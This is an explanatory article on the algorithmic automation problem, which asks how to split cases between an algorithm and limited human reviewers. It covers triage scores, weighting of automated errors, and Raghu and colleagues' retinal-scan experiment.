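# The algorithmic automation problem: when an algorithm should decide a case and when it should delegate it to a human

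## Why is it not enough to ask whether the algorithm or the human is more accurate?

The algorithmic automation problem is how to choose which cases an algorithm should decide by itself and which a human should decide, given that human time is limited. A case is a single item awaiting a decision, such as an eye scan, a social media post or an exam answer. The name comes from *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019), in which Raghu, Blumer and colleagues responded to a common way of discussing machine learning in medicine. When a program read X-rays or eye scans about as well as specialists did, or better, people took this as the main evidence on whether the program should replace the specialists. Raghu and colleagues objected that this comparison leaves out the decision about which cases to give to the program. An organisation that makes this decision well may make fewer errors than either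 the program or the specialists would if they decided every case.

### Predictions, errors and confidence

Most of the tasks in this literature are predictions with a yes-or-no answer, though a prediction here need not concern the future. A doctor makes one when judging from a photograph of the back of the eye whether the patient needs a specialist, as does a moderator when judging whether a post is hate speech. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) use the moderator as their running example in *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of systems that mix human and machine decisions. They warn that this yes-or-no judgment is harder than it looks because platforms keep revising their rules, the rules are vague, and the meaning of a message may depend on an event elsewhere.

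Ground truth is the answer used to score both the human and the algorithm. For an eye photograph, it might be the grade that several doctors agree on after discussing the image. Raghu and colleagues used a grade of this kind and called it a proxy for the patient's true condition. So when a study reports that doctors "erred", it may only mean that individual doctors, working alone, disagreed with a panel that had conferred.

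The error rate is the share of cases where an answer differs from the ground truth, so 40 wrong answers on 1,000 scans make an error rate of 4%. It counts false alarms and misses alike. A false alarm is a "yes" where the truth is "no", as when a clinic refers a healthy patient to a specialist. A miss is a "no" where the truth is "yes", as when the clinic sends a sick patient home. The error rate can therefore mislead badly when one answer is rare. If 50 patients in 1,000 are ill, a program that always answers "healthy" has an error rate of only 5%, but it misses every ill patient. Many algorithms produce a number between 0 and 1 and answer "yes" above some cutoff, so their operators can lower the cutoff to get fewer misses but more false alarms.

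Confidence is the probability that an algorithm assigns to its own answer being right. If a program estimates a 90% chance of disease and answers "yes", its confidence is 90%. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right, so about 80 of every 100 answers given with 80% confidence are correct.

An algorithm can be calibrated and still not help us choose who should decide a case. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to a grouping of the cases. Within each group, the probability that the algorithm reports must equal the average frequency of the outcome. The groups can be very fine or very coarse. If all patients form one group, a program that reports a 5% chance of illness for every patient is calibrated as long as 5% of patients are ill, but its reports can't be used to pick out the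 difficult cases. To be useful for that choice, confidence has to be roughly right and also differ between the cases that the algorithm handles well and those that it handles badly.

### Deciding, advising and delegating

An organisation that has both an algorithm and human experts can combine them in several ways, which discussions of "AI plus humans" often fail to distinguish. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) illustrates some of them with a program that prioritises patients for emergency care in an overcrowded hospital. Under full automation, if the program classes a patient as ineligible, the patient is barred with no human involved. In another version, the program makes a preliminary determination, which a nurse approves or overrides before it takes effect.

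Under delegation, the program in the same hospital would instead decide by itself on the patients whose cases it handles reliably and pass the rest to the nurse, who would decide on them. The nurse would never look at the first group. The algorithmic automation problem concerns this arrangement, which is also called selective automation.

The popular phrase "human in the loop" can refer to a person who oversees a system's output or to one who weighs that output alongside other information before acting. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) illustrates the difference with two examples. Judges who consult a risk score still decide every case themselves. On Facebook and other platforms, an algorithm filters out content that is easy to recognise as inappropriate, and human moderators screen the rest. In a less common design, which Nalisnick and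 colleagues call combination, a formula merges a human answer and a machine answer to the same case. Astronomers have identified supernovae this way, using classifications from volunteers and a neural network. Nalisnick and colleagues describe assistance, their word for advising, as by far the most popular of these designs.

An algorithm that only advises may improve the nurse's decisions, but the nurse still has to attend to every patient. Punzi and colleagues note that people are usually the bottleneck and cannot monitor every prediction. Delegation is one way to ease the shortage of human time, but nobody checks the cases that the algorithm keeps, so mistakes it makes with high confidence go uncorrected. Delegation also doesn't settle whether the human should see the algorithm's estimate on the cases passed on. Raghu and colleagues treated this as a separate question, and their main calculations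 do not assume that doctors use the algorithm's output.

The distinction matters for reading the evidence because most experiments on humans and AI have tested advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in average performance in units of standard deviation (Hedges' g). People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

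In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people and an AI tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. On classifying images of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and people with its advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, giving people the final decision works worst when the algorithm's advantage over them is greatest.

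The pattern has held with newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Human-AI combinations again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from the 171 comparisons in which researchers had also measured the AI by itself.

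These averages come mostly from studies of AI advice. That record is large and rather discouraging, but we can learn little from it about whether delegation helps or hurts. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments fixed in advance which parts of the work would go to the human and which to the AI. Their pooled result was positive (g = 0.22), but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with a real loss as well as a large gain. Those experiments also divided a job into sub-tasks, which is not quite the same as dividing a set of similar cases. The 2026 analysis found better results where there was some division of labour, but Vaccaro and colleagues call that analysis exploratory and do not claim that the division caused the improvement.

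### What an average hides

Comparing error rates shows only whether the algorithm or the human should decide if one of them had to decide every case. Raghu and colleagues observe that people who rely on this comparison are "implicitly assuming that we will automate all instances or none". An organisation that can split the cases between them needs to know how likely each is to err on each case, which varies a great deal. In Raghu and colleagues' test on eye scans, the algorithm was more accurate overall, but doctors were less likely to err on about 5% of the images.

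An example with invented numbers shows why a minority like that can matter. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 eye photographs, of which 900 are sharp and 100 are blurred. The algorithm errs on 1% of the sharp photographs and 30% of the blurred ones, for a total of 9 + 30 = 39 errors. The doctors err on 5% of the sharp photographs and 12% of the blurred ones, for a total of 45 + 12 = 57 errors. The algorithm is better on average, so a clinic choosing between the two would automate everything. But if the clinic delegates the blurred photographs to the doctors and lets the algorithm decide the others, the total falls to 9 + 12 = 21 errors, close to half of what the algorithm would make alone. The doctors also have 900 fewer photographs to read than if they read them all, and could spend some of the time they save on second opinions about the blurred ones.

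Even when the algorithm and the human make different mistakes, the gain depends on something observable that indicates beforehand which of them is likely to err. The clinic can act on blur because it is visible before anyone knows the correct diagnosis. If the clinic instead delegated 100 photographs at random, it should expect about 41 errors, slightly more than under full automation, because the algorithm would do better on most of those photographs.

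Average accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose half of the 1,000 photographs are now blurred, while the algorithm and the doctors perform as before on each kind of photograph. The algorithm now makes 155 errors and the doctors make 85, so the doctors are more accurate on average. The best split is still to automate the sharp photographs and delegate the blurred ones, which results in 65 errors. A clinic that compared only averages would have switched from automating every case to automating none, and both policies produce more errors than the split. Raghu and colleagues make the general claim that automating some cases may still be the best policy even where an algorithm does not beat the experts.

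When engineers can identify the cases on which an algorithm does badly, they should often fix the algorithm. But *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes situations in which more training data of the same kind will not help. The input may lack the information that separates a "yes" from a "no", or the chosen type of model may be unable to represent the true pattern. A case can also be unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken or the world has changed. Sometimes the human has the missing information. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that a doctor who has treated a patient for years knows things that are not in a medical image. They add that when people do better because of information the system cannot observe, the system will have trouble telling which cases to send them.

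Not every task may have a minority of cases worth delegating. If the algorithm is at least as accurate as the available humans on every group of cases identifiable in advance, delegation cannot reduce the number of errors, and comparing average accuracy leads to the right policy. Whether this condition holds has to be checked for each task, and overall error rates are not enough to check it.

### Where the question came from

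The idea of letting a machine decline to answer goes back at least to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which analysed how a pattern recognition system should balance errors against refusals. By the early 1990s, researchers were testing the idea on machines that read hand-printed forms. *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems* (Garris and Wilson, 1992) describes a system at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that set aside doubtful characters, such as a 3 that looked like an 8, for a human to type in. Rejecting more characters meant fewer errors in the data but more of the typing that the machine was supposed to reduce.

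These "reject option" methods mostly considered the machine's uncertainty and applied the same penalty to every case passed to a human. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) argued in *Predict Responsibly* that the human's weaknesses should count too, and named their approach learning to defer. In their example, a program is poor at detecting non-pigmented melanoma, a form of skin cancer. An ordinary reject rule would pass such cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting this form, the program should probably decide despite its uncertainty.

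Two years later, Raghu and colleagues took up the question with a focus on medical imaging. Their paper kept the comparison between human and machine on each case, and added a limit on total human effort, which could be divided unevenly so that several doctors read a hard scan and none read an easy one.

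## How did Raghu and colleagues formulate the problem?

Raghu and colleagues imagine a planner who wants as few errors as possible on a batch of cases. They formulate a single optimisation problem in which the planner chooses which cases to automate and how to divide the human effort among the rest.

### The objective

Let U be the whole batch of cases, x a single case, and g(x) the algorithm's error on x. If we count mistakes, g(x) is 0 when the algorithm is right and 1 when it is wrong. Nobody knows in advance which it will be, so in practice the planner works with expected values. A g(x) of 0.05 then means that the algorithm has a 5% chance of erring on x.

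Human error depends on both the case and the effort people put into it, so f(x, k) is the error that remains after people have spent k units of effort on case x. Raghu and colleagues let k stand for the number of doctors who look at a scan or for the total time they spend on it. It is easiest to think of k as a number of readings, where a reading is one doctor looking once at one scan. A second or third reading may help a great deal on one scan and not at all on another. Hospitals have to decide how much effort to give each case even without an algorithm, since a hospital that asks for second opinions on only some patients is already giving different cases different values of k.

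The planner divides U into a set S, which the algorithm decides, and a set T, which goes to humans. Every case belongs to exactly one of them. Each case x in T receives some number of readings, kₓ, and the planner has B readings in all. The problem is then:

> Choose S, T and the kₓ to minimise
> (sum of g(x) over all x in S) + (sum of f(x, kₓ) over all x in T),
> subject to (sum of kₓ over all x in T) ≤ B.

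If S contains every case, the work is fully automated and only the algorithm's errors remain. If T contains every case, humans do all the work, though the planner must still decide how to share out the readings. A comparison of average accuracy covers only these two extremes.

Under the budget B, a reading used on one scan is no longer available for another. Many later methods for learning to defer dropped this constraint. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) criticised them for it in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, using the example of a team that checks online purchases for fraud. If one analyst is the most accurate on every purchase, a rule that picks the most accurate person for each one will send that analyst everything. If that analyst's hours are limited, they should instead get the purchases their colleagues are most likely to get wrong.

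To solve the problem exactly, the planner would need to know g for every case and f for every case at every level of effort, and nobody has these numbers. Raghu and colleagues therefore listed three things to work on: better estimates of the algorithm's error on each case, better estimates of human error, and better ways of allocating effort once the estimates exist.

### A version that sorting can solve

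Raghu and colleagues simplified the allocation by giving every delegated case the same amount of effort. If the algorithm decides a fraction α of N cases, humans decide the remaining fraction, β = 1 − α. The budget is B = cN readings, where c is the number of readings per case if humans read everything. Each delegated case then gets c/β readings. With 1,000 readings for 1,000 scans, for example, automating 80% of the scans leaves five readings for each of the other 200.

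It remains to pick the cases. Start from full automation, where the total error is the sum of g(x) over the whole batch. Handing a case to humans removes g(x) from this total and adds f(x, c/β). The new total is therefore:

> (sum of g(x) over all x in U) + (sum of [f(x, c/β) − g(x)] over all x in T).

The sum over U is the same whichever cases the planner delegates, so only the part in square brackets matters. This difference, human error minus algorithm error, is the triage score. A positive score means the algorithm should do better than the available human effort. For a given α, the planner sorts the cases by triage score, automates the αN cases with the highest scores and delegates the others. The planner repeats this for different values of α and keeps the one with the lowest total error. The planner has to recalculate the scores each time, because delegating fewer cases leaves more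 readings for each, which changes f.

If f and g were known exactly, this procedure would find, for each α, the best division that splits effort evenly. It ranks cases by the gap between the human's and the algorithm's error rates rather than by difficulty. A scan that both get wrong half the time has a score of zero, because sending it to a doctor would not reduce the expected error.

Sorting also relies on the algorithm staying the same whichever cases it keeps. De, Okati and colleagues (2020), in *Classification Under Human Assistance*, studied a close variant in which engineers retrain the algorithm on the cases assigned to it. The algorithm's error on one case then depends on which other cases it keeps, so the planner can no longer score cases one at a time. De and colleagues proved that this version is NP-hard for a broad class of classifiers, so there is probably no fast method for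 finding the exact best division.

### An invented example with 1,000 scans

The following numbers are invented. A clinic has 1,000 scans and enough doctors for 1,000 readings. The scans come in three kinds, which the clinic can tell apart in advance. The triage scores are in percentage points and are calculated for one reading per scan.

| Kind of scan | Number | Algorithm's error rate | Human error rate, one reading | Algorithm's errors | Human errors | Triage score |
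|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 400 | 0% | 1.5% | 0 | 6 | +1.5 |
| Middling | 550 | 5% | 8% | 27.5 | 44 | +3 |
| Odd | 50 | 25% | 10% | 12.5 | 5 | −15 |
| All | 1,000 | 4% | 5.5% | 40 | 55 | |

The algorithm alone makes 40 errors and the humans alone make 55, so the algorithm is better on average. But the odd scans have a negative triage score, and if the clinic delegates only those, the total falls to 0 + 27.5 + 5 = 32.5 errors.

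The middling scans score ahead of the easy ones in the queue for automation. The algorithm never errs on an easy scan, but doctors rarely do either, so automating one lowers the total less. If extra readings make no difference, the total is 55 when humans decide everything (α = 0). Automating the middling scans (α = 0.55) lowers it to 38.5, and automating the easy ones as well (α = 0.95) lowers it to 32.5. Automating the odd scans too raises it to 40.

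Extra readings can also reduce errors. At α = 0.95, the clinic has 1,000 readings for 50 scans, or 20 each. If this cuts human error on the odd scans from 10% to 6%, the doctors make 3 errors instead of 5, and the total falls to 30.5. The clinic then makes 9.5 fewer errors than under full automation. Assigning the odd scans to doctors accounts for 7.5 of these, and the extra readings for the other 2.

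The total of 30.5 may not be the lowest achievable. When one scan gets twenty readings, the last few probably add almost nothing. If three readings were enough to bring human error on a middling scan from 8% to below 5%, the clinic should use some of its readings on such scans. The error rates for a single reading don't show how much additional readings would help, so the formulation needs f as a function of effort.

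### What an even split gives up

The first few extra readings seem to reduce human error the most. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, pooled independent diagnoses of 1,572 teaching cases on an online platform. Single users, who included medical students, were right 62.5% of the time. Groups of two did 12.5 percentage points better, groups of five did 17.8 points better, and groups of nine were right 85.6% of the time. The second person added more than twice as much accuracy as the next three together. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the top three listed. This is a looser test than a yes-or-no decision, so the figures do not carry over directly to eye scans.

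These are averages over many cases, and an even split treats every delegated case as if it followed the average. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, simulated groups of British general practitioners and took each group's most common diagnosis. This was more accurate than the average individual doctor overall, but it did not improve accuracy on every patient case. They had expected pooling to work where the most common answer is right and doctors make different mistakes. When most doctors get a case wrong, adding votes makes a wrong verdict more likely. For example, if each doctor independently has a 60% chance of erring, a majority of three errs about 65% of the time.

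To see what this costs, take the 50 odd scans again and suppose that the clinic has only 100 readings for them. A single doctor errs on 10% of them. On 25 of the scans, doctors make independent slips. On the other 25, the picture misleads every doctor in the same way, so that further readings change nothing. An even split provides two readings per scan. When two doctors disagree, a coin toss has to settle it, and the error rate stays at exactly 10%, which makes 5 errors. The clinic would do better to give three readings to each scan in the first group and one to each scan in the second. A majority of three independent doctors errs on only 2.8% of scans, so the total falls to 0.7 + 2.5 = 3.2 errors with the same number of readings. (A planner who handed out readings one at a time, always to the scan where the next one helped most, would miss this, because the second reading is worthless until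 there is a third.)

The clinic can only do this if it can tell the two groups apart beforehand. In the companion paper *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) trained models to predict from an eye photograph how much doctors would disagree about it. In one of their examples, two photographs both showed no disease according to the final consensus, but every doctor had agreed on one, while the grades for the other were widely spread. The models ranked photographs by their need for a second opinion about as accurately as collecting five doctors' grades for each would. That is good evidence that some of what an even split gives up is recoverable, although disagreement is not the same as benefit from another reading, since doctors who all make the same mistake do not disagree.

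The size of the loss depends on how much the cases differ. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies a related problem, in which a firm uses human answers to correct AI estimates of averages, such as the mean response to a survey question. The best allocation follows a square-root rule. If two questions are equally important and cost the same to ask, one with four times the remaining variance should get twice as many human answers. In a simulation with very uneven AI quality, an even split did 36.4% worse than the best possible allocation on the quantity being minimised, and a method that learned the allocation as it went did 3.4% worse. On a real survey with 68 questions, the same method saved at most 4.5% of the human answers that an even split needed for the same accuracy. Estimating an average is easier to analyse than deciding single cases,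 but in both, uneven effort should help only when the cases differ.

Later work on learning to defer has also moved away from giving every case equal effort. In *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) let the number of experts consulted vary from case to case. On two standard collections of small images, they reported higher accuracy at lower cost than with a fixed number. Their method sets a price for each consultation instead of a total budget. The system can then decide each case separately, but someone has to choose a price at which demand for consultations matches the number of doctors available.

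When the readings did not divide equally, Raghu and colleagues gave the leftover ones to the hardest cases, as ranked by the triage scores.

### When an algorithm's error counts for more

So far an error costs the same whoever makes it. A planner may disagree, and Raghu and colleagues mention two possible reasons: an automated error may be harder to notice and correct, and the people affected may prefer human decisions. They therefore added a weight, λ (lambda), to the algorithm's errors:

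> λ × (sum of g(x) over all x in S) + (sum of f(x, kₓ) over all x in T).

With λ = 2, one error by the algorithm counts as much as two by humans. The only change to the derivation above is that the triage score becomes f − λg.

Some evidence suggests that people do hold machines to a stricter standard. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, polled staff at a Danish radiology department about reports on knee osteoarthritis. The 44 people in the analysis would accept an average error rate of 11.3% from human readers but only 6.8% from AI. Treating the ratio of these rates as the weight λ gives a value of about 1.7. This is only a rough estimate, because the poll was taken informally at a morning meeting, the respondents included secretaries, and they were not asked to trade one kind of error against the other.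 Swedish women interviewed for *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were also much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from an AI.

One might think that a large enough λ would always favour leaving everything to humans. That is what a comparison of totals implies. In the invented example, humans make 55 errors and the algorithm makes 40, so all-human work beats full automation as soon as λ exceeds 55/40, or about 1.4. The picture changes when the clinic can split the scans. These are the results at λ = 2, with one reading for each delegated scan:

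| Policy | Errors by the algorithm | Errors by humans | Weighted total at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| Delegate only the odd scans | 27.5 | 5 | 60 |
| Humans decide everything | 0 | 55 | 55 |
| Delegate the odd and middling scans | 0 | 49 | 49 |

The middling scans now go to humans, because the algorithm's 5% error rate counts as 10%, which is more than the doctors' 8%. The switch happens at λ = 1.6, slightly below the weight implied by the Danish poll. The easy scans stay with the algorithm at any λ, because it makes no errors on them. Delegating them would add six errors and use up 400 readings that could go to harder scans.

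A high λ can lead to more errors overall, though. The best policy at λ = 2 leads to 49 wrong answers, while delegating only the odd scans leads to 32.5. The clinic accepts 16.5 more errors so that the algorithm makes none, and patients who care only about getting the right answer would be worse off. The clinic could reduce the number of extra errors by using the 400 readings that remain after 600 scans are delegated.

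The argument that some automation survives any λ holds only if the algorithm's error rate on some cases is exactly zero, which no test can establish. Raghu and colleagues did find a large group of eye scans on which their algorithm made no errors. Suppose the clinic's 0% comes from a test on 400 easy scans. At the usual 95% level, no errors in 400 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.75%. At that rate, a λ of 2 would cancel the algorithm's advantage over doctors who err on 1.5% of scans. With a λ of 100, the clinic would need about 20,000 test scans without an error to be equally sure that automation was worthwhile. Raghu and colleagues are right that a large λ need not end automation, but a larger λ means that more testing is needed to justify the automation that remains.

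### What the model assumes

The objective assumes that errors can be added up, so forty errors count the same whether they are scattered over a year or all happen on the day after a faulty software update. Two of the Swedish women raised this concern, saying that an AI's mistakes could be catastrophic because they would be systematic, whereas one radiologist might miss a few cancers in a day. Raising λ does not really address their worry, since it increases the weight of every automated error by the same factor, including the isolated ones. A planner who minds misses more than false alarms is easier to accommodate, because the loss function can give misses more weight.

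The model also treats the cases as independent. De and colleagues explicitly assume in their version that human judgments are independent, which lets them write total human error as a sum over cases. Expected errors add up even when they are correlated, but correlation changes how much the total varies, so a clinic expecting 30 errors might see 5 one month and 100 the next. Dependence is a bigger problem when the outcome of one case changes what is at stake in another. If a clinic photographs both of a patient's eyes and correctly refers the patient on the basis of the left one, a miss on the right eye may do no harm, yet the objective still counts it in full.

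Finally, f(x, k) depends only on the case and the effort spent on it. This assumes that a doctor is as likely to misread an odd scan when it arrives among hundreds of ordinary ones as when it arrives in a pile of odd ones. That is a strong assumption, because delegation changes which cases people see all day, and Leitão and colleagues point out that decision-makers may change their behaviour as they learn and update their beliefs. How much this matters depends on how far the human error is below the algorithm's weighted error. In the invented example with λ = 1, human error on the odd scans could rise from 10% to almost 25% and delegating them would still be the better choice. At λ = 2, the middling scans go to humans because the human error is 8% and the algorithm's weighted error is 10%, so the decision would reverse if doctors became slightly worse at reading them.

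## What did the test on eye scans find?

Raghu and colleagues tested their formulation on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to look for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by high blood sugar. The disease is treatable if caught early, but it remains a leading cause of blindness. Algorithms had already outperformed eye doctors, on average, at detecting the disease, so by the usual comparison the task was a good candidate for full automation.

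### The photographs and their grades

Doctors grade each photograph from 1 to 5: no retinopathy, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. They call disease of grade 3 or above referable, because those patients need to see a specialist. The experiment combines the five grades into two categories, referable and not referable.

The algorithm learned from a large set of photographs, most of which had only one to three grades from individual doctors, and such grades are inconsistent. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) reports that doctors grading photographs of this kind agreed with each other only 55.4% of the time. Doctors who graded the same photograph again later gave it the same grade 70.7% of the time.

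Raghu and colleagues scored the algorithm and the doctors on a much smaller set of photographs. Each photograph had many individual grades and one adjudicated grade from a panel discussion, which served as ground truth. They do not give the size of this set, but they cite its source as *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* by Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017). Krause and colleagues collected 1,958 photographs from about 1,000 people, of which 1,813 were clear enough to grade. Three retina specialists graded every photograph alone and then resolved their disagreements face to face. They found referable disease in 210 photographs, or 11.6%. The specialists said they had worked more precisely than they would in everyday practice, so some of the "errors" of ordinary doctors reflect an unusually strict standard.

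This is probably the same set, but there are two discrepancies. Krause and colleagues had six doctors' grades for each photograph, while *Direct Uncertainty Prediction with Applications to Healthcare* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018), an early version of the companion paper, describes an adjudicated set with about 20 grades per photograph. The miss and false-alarm rates of Krause and colleagues' six doctors also imply an average error rate of about 3.9%, compared with about 5.5% for the doctors in the 2019 experiment. Perhaps more doctors graded the same photographs later. 1,813 is the best figure available, but any count of errors based on it is approximate.

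### How the algorithm reached a yes or no

The algorithm was an Inception-v3 network, a standard image-recognition model, which had already been trained to classify everyday objects. Raghu and colleagues trained it further to output a probability for each of the five grades, matching the spread of the doctors' grades. If three doctors had given a photograph grades 2, 3 and 3, the target probabilities were one third for grade 2 and two thirds for grade 3. The probabilities of grades 3, 4 and 5 add up to m(x), the network's estimate of the probability that photograph x shows referable disease.

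A network trained on doctors' grades can do better than the doctors because random mistakes in the grades largely cancel out over many examples. Guan and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They deliberately changed half of the training labels to wrong digits, and the network still misclassified only 2.29% of new digits, compared with 1.01% when all the labels were correct. Mistakes that most doctors make in the same way do not cancel out, and a network can learn them.

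Raghu and colleagues chose the cutoff on m(x) for a "yes" so that the algorithm would refer as many patients as the doctors would by majority grade, because the health system can already handle that number. In Krause and colleagues' set, the majority of the six doctors referred 186 photographs, although 210 showed referable disease. An algorithm limited to 186 referrals would miss at least 24 cases, however well it ranked the photographs. Those 24 misses make up about a third of the errors behind the algorithm's 4% error rate.

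Krause and colleagues also tested their own algorithm, a more advanced network with a cutoff that strongly favoured referral. The counts below follow from their results on the 1,813 photographs.

| Who decides | Misses | False alarms | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ophthalmologist (average of three) | 51 | 29 | 4.5% |
| Majority of three ophthalmologists | 34 | 31 | 3.6% |
| Majority of six doctors | 32 | 8 | 2.2% |
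| Krause and colleagues' algorithm | 6 | 123 | 7.1% |

Their algorithm has the highest error rate in the table and by far the fewest misses. In their 2018 paper, Raghu and colleagues call a miss the most serious clinical mistake, so many clinics would prefer this algorithm to one with a lower error rate. The 2019 experiment gives misses and false alarms equal weight. Raghu and colleagues also repeated their comparison with the F1 score, which combines the share of referable cases found with the share of referrals that are correct, and triage did better on that measure too.

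### Who errs on which photograph

To compare the doctors with the algorithm on individual photographs, Raghu and colleagues needed an error probability for both. The doctors' error probability on a photograph was the share of them whose yes-or-no answer differed from the adjudicated one. If 3 of 12 doctors disagreed with the adjudicated answer, their error probability was 25%.

For the algorithm, they could not simply use m(x), because the outputs of deep networks are often badly calibrated. They used only the order in which m(x) ranks the photographs, and repeated the following steps 2,000 times:

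1. Draw one stored doctor's grade at random for every photograph, and count how many of the drawn grades are referable. Call this number R.
2. Label the R photographs with the highest m(x) as referable and the rest as non-referable.
3. Compare each label with the adjudicated grade.

The algorithm's error probability on a photograph is the share of the 2,000 rounds in which its label was wrong.

With these probabilities, the doctors were less likely to err than the algorithm on about 5% of the photographs. The algorithm was less likely to err on a larger share.

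The procedure makes that figure less informative than it looks. The ranking is the same in every round, and only R changes. If doctors err on 5.5% of 1,813 photographs, the standard deviation of R is at most about 10. A photograph more than 20 places from the usual cutoff therefore gets the same label in nearly every round, and its error probability is close to 0 or 1. Only about 40 photographs can fall clearly in between. On a photograph that the algorithm always gets wrong, the doctors count as better if even one of them got it right. An algorithm with a 4% error rate would therefore do worse than the doctors on roughly 4% of photographs even if its mistakes were random. The 5% figure alone does not show that anyone could have picked out those photographs beforehand.

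Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks to predict errors. Both take as input the main network's internal summary of a photograph, from the layer just before its output. One predicts whether the main network's yes-or-no answer will match that of the doctors who graded the photograph. The other predicts whether doctors will disagree with each other, an approach from their earlier work. To train the second network, they split the grades for each photograph into two halves, turned each half into a single yes or no, and recorded whether the two answers matched. They used the difference between the two networks' predictions as the triage score.

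Neither network was trained on adjudicated grades, so when every doctor overlooked the same sign of disease, the training data recorded agreement and therefore a low human error. The first predictor was also trained on the main network's mistakes on photographs that the main network had already learned from, and networks usually make fewer mistakes on such photographs than on new ones. Because of these handicaps, the triage that Raghu and colleagues achieved is probably not the best that this kind of data allows.

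### The gain from triage

Raghu and colleagues then simulated a clinic. They sorted the photographs by triage score, automated a fraction α of them, and split the human readings evenly among the rest. For each delegated photograph, they drew its share of readings at random from the stored grades and took the majority answer. They repeated this for different values of α, with total budgets that averaged one, two and three readings per photograph across the whole set.

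The error rate was about 5.5% with the doctors alone, about 4% with full automation, and about 3.5% with what Raghu and colleagues call optimal triage. On 1,813 photographs, that is about 100, 73 and 63 errors.

The advantage over doctors working alone is about 37 errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. The advantage over full automation is only about nine errors, and its reliability depends on how many of the algorithm's answers the doctors changed. If they corrected nine errors and introduced none, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If they corrected 25 and introduced 16, a difference at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in five. The rounded error rates are consistent with both possibilities.

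The choice of α probably also makes the result look better than it is. Raghu and colleagues tried different values on the evaluation photographs and looked for the best, so some of the nine errors avoided may reflect a value that happened to suit these photographs. A stricter test would choose α on one half of the set and measure the error on the other half. Still, triage beat both alternatives over a range of α and with all three budgets of human readings. It also beat them when the algorithm's answer counted as an extra vote on the delegated photographs, and when 30% or 40% of the grades, instead of half, were enough for a referral. Using m(1 − m), a crude measure of the algorithm's uncertainty that is highest when m is 0.5, also improved on full automation, but by less. These checks mostly reuse the same photographs, so they test the method's robustness more than they rule out luck in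 the sample.

Raghu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on a second set of photographs, each of which had many individual grades but no adjudicated grade. They used half of each photograph's grades to form the ground truth and the other half to simulate the doctors. Triage again did better than full automation or doctors alone. The doctors were less likely than the algorithm to err on around 10% of these photographs, twice the share in the main set, but this comparison favours the doctors because both halves will probably contain the same mistake if most doctors miss the disease in a photograph. The simulated doctors then count as right, and an algorithm that detects the disease counts as wrong.

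The simulation also can't show whether delegation changes human error, because the doctors who gave the stored grades were not reading a pile selected for difficulty. The stored grades can run out too. If the clinic automates 95% of the photographs and its overall budget allows an average of three readings per photograph, each delegated photograph should get 60 readings, about three times the number of grades per photograph in the 2018 description of the set. Drawing the same grades again would not add new opinions.

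Doctors at other clinics may be much more or less accurate. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports that graders in Thailand's national screening programme caught between 41% and 91% of cases with moderate or worse disease, depending on the region. Some photographs worth delegating to the best of these graders would not be worth delegating to the worst, so a clinic would have to estimate its own doctors' errors before using this kind of triage rule.

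Raghu and colleagues also measured ideal triage, which sorts photographs by the actual error probabilities instead of the predicted ones. It did much better than triage with the trained predictors. Because of this gap, they suggest that better triage might reduce errors more than further small improvements in the algorithm's diagnoses.

Better prediction can never close all of that gap. Suppose an algorithm errs on 4% of photographs at random, and doctors err on 5.5%, also at random. No predictor could then improve on full automation. Yet ideal triage would send the doctors only the photographs the algorithm got wrong, and the error rate would fall to 5.5% of 4%, or about 0.2%. Ideal triage had a further advantage in the experiment, because the stored grades that determined the doctors' error probabilities also supplied their simulated answers. The gap is an upper limit on what better prediction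 could achieve, and the experiment doesn't show how much of it is achievable.

### The photographs with no observed errors

When Raghu and colleagues sorted the photographs by m(1 − m), starting with those on which the algorithm was most certain, they also found that it made no errors on the first 35%. With the two error predictors, this share rose to 44%. The result held each of the three times they trained the diagnostic network.

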